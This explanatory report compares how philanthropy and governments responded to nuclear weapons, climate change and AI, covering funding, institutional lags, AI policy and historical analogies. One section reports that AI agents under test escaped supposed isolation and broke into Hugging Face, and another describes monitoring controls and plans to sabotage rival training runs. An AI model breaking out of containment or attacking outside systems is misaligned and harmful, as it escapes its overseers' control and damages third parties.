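Climate foundations began with a plan, *Design to Win* (2007), which consultants wrote for Hewlett, Packard and other foundations. It calculated which industries and regions could cut emissions most and advised donors to concentrate there. It also called for about $600 million a year in additional giving and expressed high hopes for a price on carbon. In 2008 the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations set up ClimateWorks to carry out the plan, and Hewlett pledged $500 million over five years.

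In the United States, the favoured way to price carbon was cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits within that limit. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Senate leaders gave up on passing one in July 2010 without holding a vote.

The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy in a 2013 paper. Large environmental groups had negotiated a compromise with big companies and assumed this would win Republican votes. But conservative activists and voters were pushing Republican politicians the other way, and the environmental groups had few local organisations to counter them. Skocpol compared them with the campaign for health reform, which had built a coalition across many states and won in March 2010. She recommended a bill that would return the money from permits to every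 citizen as a dividend, so that voters had something to defend.

Joseph Romm, a climate writer and former energy official, replied that Skocpol put too little blame on President Obama, because he had put health care first and done little for the climate bill. The comparison with health reform also has a weakness, since most Senate Democrats already agreed on expanding health insurance. Those from coal and oil states had reasons to oppose a carbon price, and better organising might not have won them over.

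The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet examined what funders did next in a 2018 study of about $557 million in grants that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. The foundations still focused mostly on renewable energy, energy efficiency and campaigns against fossil fuels, and gave very little attention to nuclear power or carbon capture. Nisbet argued that this narrowed the choices in public debate and tied climate to one side of politics. His criticism partly conflicts with Skocpol's, because the mass campaigns she wanted could deepen the partisan division that worried him.

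Funders can answer that solar and wind power became far cheaper during the 2010s, though public subsidies and Chinese factories contributed much more to this than foundation grants did. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is evidence for both sides. It avoided a carbon price and offered tax credits for many technologies, including nuclear power and carbon capture, much as Nisbet would have advised. But Congress cut back many of the credits in 2025, after Republicans took control, which suggests that the law lacked the broad public support Skocpol thought necessary.

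### From a climate programme to every programme

Climate giving kept growing after the defeat of 2010. Inside Philanthropy's *Climate Funding Surged Last Year* (2022) puts foundation giving to cut emissions at $900 million in 2015, and ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* puts it at $6 billion in 2024. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) includes individual donors and puts the 2024 total between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, about 2.1% of all charitable giving worldwide.

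Skocpol's complaint remains unresolved despite the larger sum. Bineshi Albert of the Climate Justice Alliance, a coalition of local groups, says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion* that the overwhelming majority of the money still goes to big environmental groups, academics and think tanks. ClimateWorks cannot confirm or refute this, because donors rarely label grants to grassroots groups separately.

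Some funders also want every grant to take climate into account. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Should Commit to Integrating Climate Work Into Everything* (2021), Maya Winkelstein, who ran the funder Open Road Alliance, opposed adding a separate climate programme. She gave the example of a school in Rwanda. Making concrete causes about 8% of the world's emissions, but she argued that a funder should not refuse to build the school, and cannot demand low-carbon concrete without paying for it. Her approach avoids the unfunded mandate that weakened mainstreaming in aid agencies.

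Climate work has spread into other programmes through adaptation. AgFunderNews' *Philanthropy can’t do it alone* reports that foundation giving for adaptation rose 120% between 2021 and 2024, while the number of foundations making such grants rose 55%. The Gates Foundation committed $1.4 billion between 2022 and 2025 to help small farmers. It already had a large farming programme, so, as with climate aid, it is unclear how much of the money was new.

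Helen Mountford, who heads ClimateWorks, recalled in a conversation published by the Packard Foundation that many climate funders had feared adaptation would take money from cutting emissions. Giving for both has risen since, so the fear looks exaggerated, though nobody knows how much more money would have gone to cutting emissions if funders had not also supported adaptation.

### Two kinds of field

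Private giving on nuclear issues was less than 1% of what foundations now give to cut emissions. The field could still influence policy because a few officials and senators made the decisions, and a Harvard researcher could meet them in person. But it had no voters or industry behind it, so it was vulnerable when the MacArthur Foundation left and arms control lost favour.

A country's emissions come from millions of vehicles, farms, factories and homes, so no small group of officials could decide to cut them. The environmental groups that bargained over cap and trade used methods close to those that had worked for Nunn–Lugar, even though their bill would have changed most people's energy costs. Skocpol's criticism is in effect that they chose the wrong model.

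### Who pays for work on AI

In 2023, donors were already hearing that AI could affect any issue they worked on. Phil Buchanan, who ran the Center for Effective Philanthropy, made that argument in *Philanthropy needs to embrace AI and fast, experts say* (Beasley, 2023), although most of the article's advice was about using chatbots for office work. The grants were small; the Rockefeller Foundation, for example, had given $200,000 to a research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a critic of the large AI companies.

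In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the initiative as an attempt to reduce the developers' influence over the technology. The NonProfit Times' *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity* lists Ford, MacArthur and Packard among the members, so foundations that built the nuclear and climate fields are now helping to build the AI field. The ten foundations' pledge averages $100 million a year, about twice the annual private giving that Toma counted for nuclear security.

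Humanity AI resembles the climate model because it works through subjects its members already fund, including the arts, labour, democracy and education. Its pooled money is a small part of the total so far. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in first awards and $10 million for an open call. Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title describes one grant of $500,000 to help journalists report on AI and another to help colleges decide how to adopt it. The members have not agreed a public baseline for the $500 million, so outsiders will find it hard to tell new grants from existing ones with an AI label.

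Funding for AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, looks more like nuclear security funding in the 1980s. It pays for research groups, fellowships and policy centres close to officials and AI companies. The largest philanthropic funder has been Coefficient Giving, which had spent roughly $336 million on AI safety by 2023, according to a tally by the researcher Stephen McAleese. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety probably depends on Coefficient Giving more than the nuclear field depended on MacArthur, which supplied about a third of that field's funding.

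The OpenAI Foundation, a much larger donor that controls the company that makes ChatGPT, may change this. In October 2025 it said it would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. If it spent 1% of that on AI risks, the $250 million would equal two and a half years of Humanity AI's pledge. But its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so criticism of AI by the experts it funds could threaten that wealth. The arms control experts paid by Ford and Carnegie could criticise weapons programmes without this conflict, because their funders' fortunes came from cars and steel.

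## Did institutions adapt faster to nuclear weapons than to climate change?

Foundations can train experts years in advance, but governments have to set up agencies, pass laws and sign treaties. Governments moved fast on nuclear weapons in some respects, but they took about as long to limit the danger as they later did with climate change. The nuclear age therefore only partly supports the claim, often made by people who want quicker action on climate or AI, that governments can move fast.

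### A table of lags

The table shows how long after a starting date each step came, to the nearest year. For nuclear weapons, the start is the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. For climate change, it is July 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about three degrees Celsius, give or take 1.5. For AI, it is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

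| Step | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated national agency | French atomic energy commission, 1945: 2 months | Australian Greenhouse Office, 1998: 19 years | British AI Safety Institute, 2023: 1 year |
| First national agency meant to limit the danger | US arms control agency, 1961: 16 years | Same office: 19 years | Same institute: 1 year |
| Large dedicated budget | US Atomic Energy Commission, 1947: 1 year | Clean energy money in the US stimulus law, 2009: 30 years | None of similar size |
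| Binding law | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946: 1 year | Finland's carbon tax, 1990: 10 years | EU AI Act in force, 2024: 2 years |
| International scientific body | UN committee on radiation, 1955: 10 years | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1988: 9 years | UN scientific panel on AI, 2025: 3 years |
| Voluntary promises by the main actors | Pause in nuclear tests, 1958: 13 years | Rich countries' aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels, 1992: 13 years | Companies' promises to the White House, 2023: 8 months; White House accord, 2026: 4 years |
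| First treaty on the subject | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1956: 11 years | UN climate convention, 1992: 13 years | Council of Europe convention, 2024: 2 years |
| Treaty limiting the leading countries | Partial test ban, 1963: 18 years | Kyoto Protocol, 1997: 18 years | None after 4 years |
| Treaty with limits or targets for most countries | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: 23 years | Paris Agreement, 2015: 36 years | None after 4 years |

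Governments acted within months when they wanted their own bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a special committee to build one. France founded its atomic energy commission that October. The US Atomic Energy Commission took over all atomic energy work on 1 January 1947, five months after Truman signed the law that created it, according to the Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946*.

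Agreement between countries took much longer. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy, but the commission was deadlocked by the end of the year. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima. The United States and the Soviet Union took 27 years, until 1972, to cap their long-range missiles.

The American commission made weapons as well as controlling them, so it is a poor comparison for an office meant to cut emissions. If the comparison covers only bodies and treaties meant to limit the danger, most of the nuclear lead disappears. The first national agency took 16 years for nuclear weapons and 19 for climate change, the international scientific body took ten and nine, and the first treaty to limit the leading countries took 18 in both cases.

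The 1963 test ban treaty included both superpowers but let them keep testing underground. The Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement includes nearly every country, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

The budget row is the hardest to define. If research counts, the first large climate budget dates to the early 1990s, when the United States was spending about $1 billion a year on studying global change. The money that came quickly for nuclear weapons went mainly into making them rather than protecting civilians.

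### How the start date changes the answer

Hiroshima and the Charney report are different kinds of starting point, since one was a catastrophe and the other a forecast. The nuclear counterpart of the Charney report came in December 1938, when German chemists found that uranium atoms split. The French commission followed that discovery by seven years, the test ban by 25 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 30.

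Climate change also had an earlier warning, in November 1965, when President Johnson's science advisers told him that carbon dioxide from burning fuel might noticeably change the climate by 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was founded 23 years after that warning, and the Kyoto Protocol was adopted 32 years after it. Counting from these earlier dates, nuclear treaties came somewhat faster than climate ones.

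Climate diplomacy was faster than nuclear diplomacy if the count starts when the public noticed each danger. In June 1988, during a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun, and the subject reached front pages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first met five months later. Governments agreed the climate convention within four years of Hansen's testimony and the Kyoto Protocol within nine and a half, about half the time from Hiroshima to the test ban.

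The AI column has the same problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the chatbot's success led lawmakers to add duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The Act became law more than three years after it was proposed.

### Why were some steps quick?

The shock of Hiroshima is the usual explanation for why governments acted faster on nuclear weapons than on climate change, whose damage arrives gradually, as floods and heatwaves that also happen without warming. The shock explains why everyone took nuclear weapons seriously at once, but not why treaties took so long. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock convinced leaders they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought the spread was inevitable. The main treaties followed later alarms: the test ban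 came after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came less than four years after China's first test.

Another explanation is the number of governments involved. Three negotiated the test ban, while a climate treaty needs almost all of them. But those three still took 18 years, and China and the United States, which together emit about two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, have never accepted binding limits on their emissions.

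Damage to the ozone layer is a useful comparison because, like climate change, it was gradual and global. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, and British researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the gases. A small number of companies made them, and DuPont, which made about a quarter, came to support limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Having few producers seems to help most when those producers can profit from the change.

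Industry seems to be one reason institutions adapted at different speeds. In 1945 no private company sold atomic bombs, so the American government could take ownership of the whole enterprise without buying anyone out. By 1979 fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and millions of workers and shareholders depended on them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or spare developing countries from limits. Dependence on fossil fuels helps explain why the US never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, though the Senate was also worried about competition from countries such as China.

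Rivalry best explains why governments set up nuclear agencies quickly but agreed to treaties slowly. Each government hurried to build weapons because it feared the other would, and neither would accept limits that might leave it behind.

When he spoke about China and AI in September 2026, President Trump, like the American officials of 1946, saw little reason to negotiate while the United States was ahead. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The same logic shows in Congress. On 18 November, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed limits on AI chip exports as something Congress might pass before the end of its term. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported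 that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding such limits to the annual defence bill. Bills on the safety of American models were further from passing.

Four cases are too few to separate these causes, which often occurred together. Later institutions also had an advantage, since the United Nations barely existed in 1945, while the UN's AI panel could copy the climate panel.

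### What governments have built for AI

Governments have set up institutions for AI faster than they did for nuclear weapons or climate change, but few of these institutions have much power. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one tests models that companies let it examine and cannot stop a release. The American one dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. The Council of Europe's convention binds only countries that ratify it, and lets them choose how to apply it to private companies. The EU AI Act is the main exception, since it bans some uses and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

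American AI policy has relied on voluntary promises. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord. Its four parts are controls that monitor models for dangerous behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). AP reports that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams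 and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to "aim" for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The 1958 pause in nuclear tests shows how such a promise can fail. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, and the binding ban followed in 1963. Countries could often detect each other's nuclear tests, but the AI companies' promises are harder to check, so the accord depends heavily on how independent the auditors turn out to be.

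### Has the Hugging Face breach acted as a focusing event?

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem to the top of the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularized the idea, thought such events seldom change policy unless someone already has a proposal ready and politicians are willing to take it up.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that do tasks on their own, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

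Congress reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents as a response. Another House bill, in September, would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI, which says the suit has no merit.

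The Kill Switch Act shows how a bill written in haste can miss the event that prompted it. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach that prompted it began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not have covered that breach.

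Other policies attributed to the breach had separate causes. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links greater pressure from federal agencies to the recent breaches and mentions the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said that the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill was a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one of four cybersecurity bills that House Republicans introduced in November came from a congressman who pointed to a worldwide failure of Microsoft's Outlook email service.

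The November elections do not show clearly how much the breach mattered to voters. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose largely because of electricity costs, noise and pollution. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been voting about their power bills.

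The breach affected diplomacy, though how much is unclear. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's admissions had drawn attention to the danger of uncontrolled agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that on 19 November the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). At the same summit Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). The next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he was then under pressure over a series of technology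 outages in the United States.

By early December Congress had passed no law in response to the breach, and the Kill Switch Act remained in committee. That is not slow by the standard of 1945. Senator Brien McMahon did not introduce the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act until more than four months after Hiroshima, and Congress took another seven months to pass it. The political conditions are less favourable now. In 1946 the Senate passed McMahon's bill unanimously and Truman wanted to sign it, while Trump prefers voluntary commitments. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but with about 60% of the seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, they would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds required to override a veto.

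## Where do the nuclear and climate comparisons fail for AI?

Comparing how quickly governments responded to nuclear weapons, climate change and AI overlooks how much the three differ. Governments built nuclear weapons to threaten other governments, while climate change is an unintended side effect of burning fuel and clearing land. People use AI because it helps them write, program, translate and look things up. AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power and electricity, so many lessons from nuclear weapons and climate change do not apply to it.

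### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, has three parts. The technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and gives the industries that use it a reason to invent things of their own. Once electric motors were cheap, for example, firms other than the motor makers had a reason to invent the refrigerator.

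AI has spread faster among individuals than among firms. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's own count of 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of American businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 24.6% in early October, and at 27.6% in health care and social assistance.

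AI also keeps improving. In 2022 ChatGPT could only exchange text with its user. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) describes an agent that works on its own virtual computer, connects to more than 10,000 services, books restaurants and orders groceries.

There is less evidence so far that other industries are inventing things around AI. Tran cites a February survey in which about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any specified task. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. AI therefore already fits the first two parts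 of the definition, but the third is still mostly a forecast.

### Nuclear weapons, climate change and AI compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To deter or destroy an enemy | None; a side effect of useful activities | To do many kinds of work |
| Who controls it | Nine governments | Nobody; billions of people and firms add to it | A few companies build the most capable models, and anyone can run the models that developers release |
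| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None; fossil fuels come from many countries | Advanced chips, which also do ordinary computing |
| Unit of measurement | Warheads, kilograms of bomb material | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None that people agree on |
| Speed | Three years from the Manhattan Project to the first bomb | Decades | Months between models, probably years for organisations to change |
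| Agreement on the danger | Near-universal after Hiroshima, though not on the remedy | Strong among scientists, weaker among politicians | Weak, even among experts |
| Can it help institutions adapt? | Hardly | No | Yes, within limits |

The difference in purpose matters most for policy. Most governments can agree that fewer warheads and lower emissions would be better, and a country can replace a coal plant with solar panels without giving up electricity. But few people want less AI use overall. A health ministry may want more AI in radiology and less in decisions about who gets treatment, so a single cap on total use would not serve its aims.

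AI risk has no common unit, which makes targets harder to write. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so countries can promise to cut emissions by a given percentage. The EU AI Act uses training computation as a stand-in, and presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If developers halved the calculations needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ in the first year could be matched three years later by one that took 2.5 × 10²⁴. The later model would have the same abilities and dangers at a quarter of the threshold.

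Even estimates of how many people use AI differ widely between surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a comparison of 16 surveys that put work-related use of AI in the United States between about 5% and 40% in mid-2024. TechInformed reports three figures for late 2025 from the same Federal Reserve note: 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. These can all be true. For example, if nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth firm has 910, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 91% of people work at a firm that does.

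The Census Bureau has also changed its question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and afterwards whether it used AI in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% the following February, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the wording. In October 2026 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order.

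Climate change is also easier to plan for than AI. A port authority can expect the sea to rise by roughly 15 to 30 centimetres between 2000 and 2050, and can build its wall accordingly. A funder of nurse training cannot tell whether AI will leave clinics needing more nurses or fewer by then. Climate scenarios mostly differ in how bad the damage will be, while AI scenarios can also differ in the direction of the change. Requiring an AI assessment for every project would therefore produce many guesses.

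Unlike a warhead or a heatwave, AI can help people adjust to it. Willison had an AI model redraw the Census chart he was writing about. Tran reports that Montana is paying for AI training at rural hospitals and clinics, where help with paperwork could leave staff more time for patients. Regulators could use AI to read company filings or look for flaws in software. But the companies they regulate can use the same tools, and often better ones, and an agency that relies on a company's model to inspect that company loses some of its independence. Most applicants for South Dakota's AI training grants wanted basic instruction, so for now many organisations need to learn how to use AI before it can speed them up.

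### What scholars still take from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The same differences often appear in these works. AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or detect with a radiation counter. Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled early nuclear work. AI is also changing unusually quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

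Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because most of the writers were not trying to copy a nuclear institution. Some borrowed concepts, as Stafford and colleagues (2022) did when they combined arms race theory with the economics of patent races and found that safety research can sometimes increase danger. Suppose a mature system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, an immature one has a 30% chance, and safety research halves both figures. If the developer would otherwise have waited for the mature system, but now feels safe enough to release the immature one, the risk rises from 10% to 15%.

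Other writers looked for warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 plans for international control. Hatz argues that we can also learn from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. Nuclear history can make bold proposals easier to discuss, too. An international monopoly on dangerous technology is harder to dismiss as fantasy because the American government once proposed one.

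Her reply is more convincing about scholarship than about policy. She selected works that drew recommendations from the nuclear case, so most of her writers already thought the comparison was worth making. She records how they used it but doesn't test whether it led to better decisions. An analogy can also make bad options look respectable. Hatz notes that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses, yet politicians and journalists still use it. A government that believes it is in an arms race has a reason to spend less time on safety.

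### The Baruch Plan as a test

Partly to learn what it implied for AI, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the American plan that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations in 1946. The physical part of the plan was control of uranium and of the plants that could make bombs, and the political part was a bargain between a country that had the bomb and one that did not.

Physical controls on nuclear weapons transfer badly to AI. Chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium, since few companies can make the most advanced ones. But Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Hatz cites, point out that chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation. Someone who stole a bomb design in 1946 still needed plutonium, which took a reactor and a chemical plant to make. But someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, has the finished model and needs far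 fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. Giving up a model is also harder to verify than handing over bombs for destruction, because a country cannot easily prove that it has kept no copy of the weights.

The 1946 planners could also separate dangerous work from safe work, at least roughly, by the type of plant. AI work can't be separated this way, because the same data centre can train both a model that finds weaknesses in banks' computers and one that teaches French. The American government already owned what it offered to hand over in 1946, whereas today it would have to take the equivalent from companies with shareholders and more than a billion users.

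The political lessons fit AI much better. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and argue that a plan that locks in one country's advantage in AI will look just as unfair to its rivals. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapon from spreading. By that reasoning, an agreement on AI is unlikely until Washington and Beijing both think restraint would make them safer.

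Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that secrecy harmed American policy because it kept officials from thinking the problem through together and damaged the trust that cooperation needs. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) adds that secrecy worked poorly, since Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that an AI developer should not postpone safety research until it is close to a powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind, leaving it little time.

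Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that these lessons come from a single case. They also describe the years around 1946 as a rare period when leaders took seriously ideas that would normally have looked naive. The atomic bombing of two cities opened that period. The Hugging Face breach did not give governments a shared picture of the danger in the same way.

### Deterrence, normal technology or diffusion?

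*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), relies most heavily on the nuclear comparison. It argues that if one country seemed about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, rivals would fear that the country would dominate them or lose control of the system. They could respond by spying, then covertly sabotaging the training run, and finally attacking data centres. Knowing this, each country would hesitate to race ahead alone. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

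Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this scheme threatens sabotage before a project succeeds. Thomas Schelling thought the United States was safer if Soviet weapons could survive a first strike. The AI scheme instead requires projects to stay easy to damage, so a country weakens the deterrent if it buries its data centres or spreads its training over many sites. Satellites could count missiles, but they can't show how close a training run is to success, so a government might strike too early out of fear or too late out of ignorance. Because AI has so many uses, the strike could also disable services that hospitals and banks rely on.

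Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they treat AI as an important tool that people can keep under control, as they did electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect these changes in work to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that nuclear-style controls would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse.

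The executives' 1.5 hours a week fit this view of the economy well, but the view is less reassuring about harm. Thousands of hospitals must reorganise before AI makes health care much cheaper, whereas one capable system, or one person using it, could do serious damage before most hospitals have adopted anything. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, similarly compares AI to nuclear technology in its worst risks and to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work. He also points out that no earlier upheaval permanently escaped the control of human institutions. This is only weak reassurance, because anyone able to make that observation lives in a world where institutions kept control.

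The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain a lasting advantage more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely than by inventing it or leading one prominent industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals economically, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could apply new machine tools across industries. Japan was strong in electronics in the 1980s, but American firms spread computing more widely through their economy.

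If Ding is right, a short lead in the best AI model matters less than teaching large numbers of people to use good ones. Minnesota State University Moorhead is taking a similar approach. Tran reports that it wants AI skills in all its courses instead of a few separate ones. But Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and in each of them the technology took decades to shift power between countries. The atomic bomb shifted power within a few years, before any economy had reorganised around it. Whether AI will follow Ding's pattern depends partly on whether it produces a decisive military advantage first.

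### What factories did with electricity

Electricity is a better comparison than nuclear weapons or climate change for AI in the ordinary work of a clinic, school or charity. The economic historian Paul David described its slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

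The delay came from the way steam-powered factories were built. One large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Owners put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and had to turn the whole system even to run one lathe. At first, many who bought electric motors replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order materials moved through them. Owners with sound old buildings had good reason to wait until they wore out.

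David attributed about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to this kind of electrification. He was writing about computers, which were then widespread but did not seem to have raised measured productivity, and he suggested that the gains might come later. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, then slowed again about ten years later. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, which would fit a similar delay.

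A charity that gives its staff a chatbot for writing the same reports is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts. The charity might gain more by asking whether anyone still needs the reports. Treating AI as a cross-cutting concern involves asking similar questions, and David's history suggests that answering them may take years.

The comparison with electricity also has faults. Factories had to wait for power lines and new buildings, while anyone with an internet connection can use the latest AI within days of its release. Unlike a motor, AI might help its owner redesign the factory. Electricity also stayed much the same once a factory had it, so a good layout remained good for decades. AI changes faster, and Tran reports that training organisations struggle to offer advanced AI courses because the material goes out of date so quickly.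 Such rapid change could shorten the delay if better models do more of the redesign, or lengthen it if managers keep waiting for the technology to settle.

Electricity was also dangerous, but on a smaller scale. American insurers and engineers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897, 15 years after Edison's power station opened. The code could work building by building because a badly wired factory mostly endangered itself and its neighbours. AI agents can do harm farther away, as when OpenAI's agents broke into one company during a test at another.

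## Which tools from these precedents are already being applied to AI?

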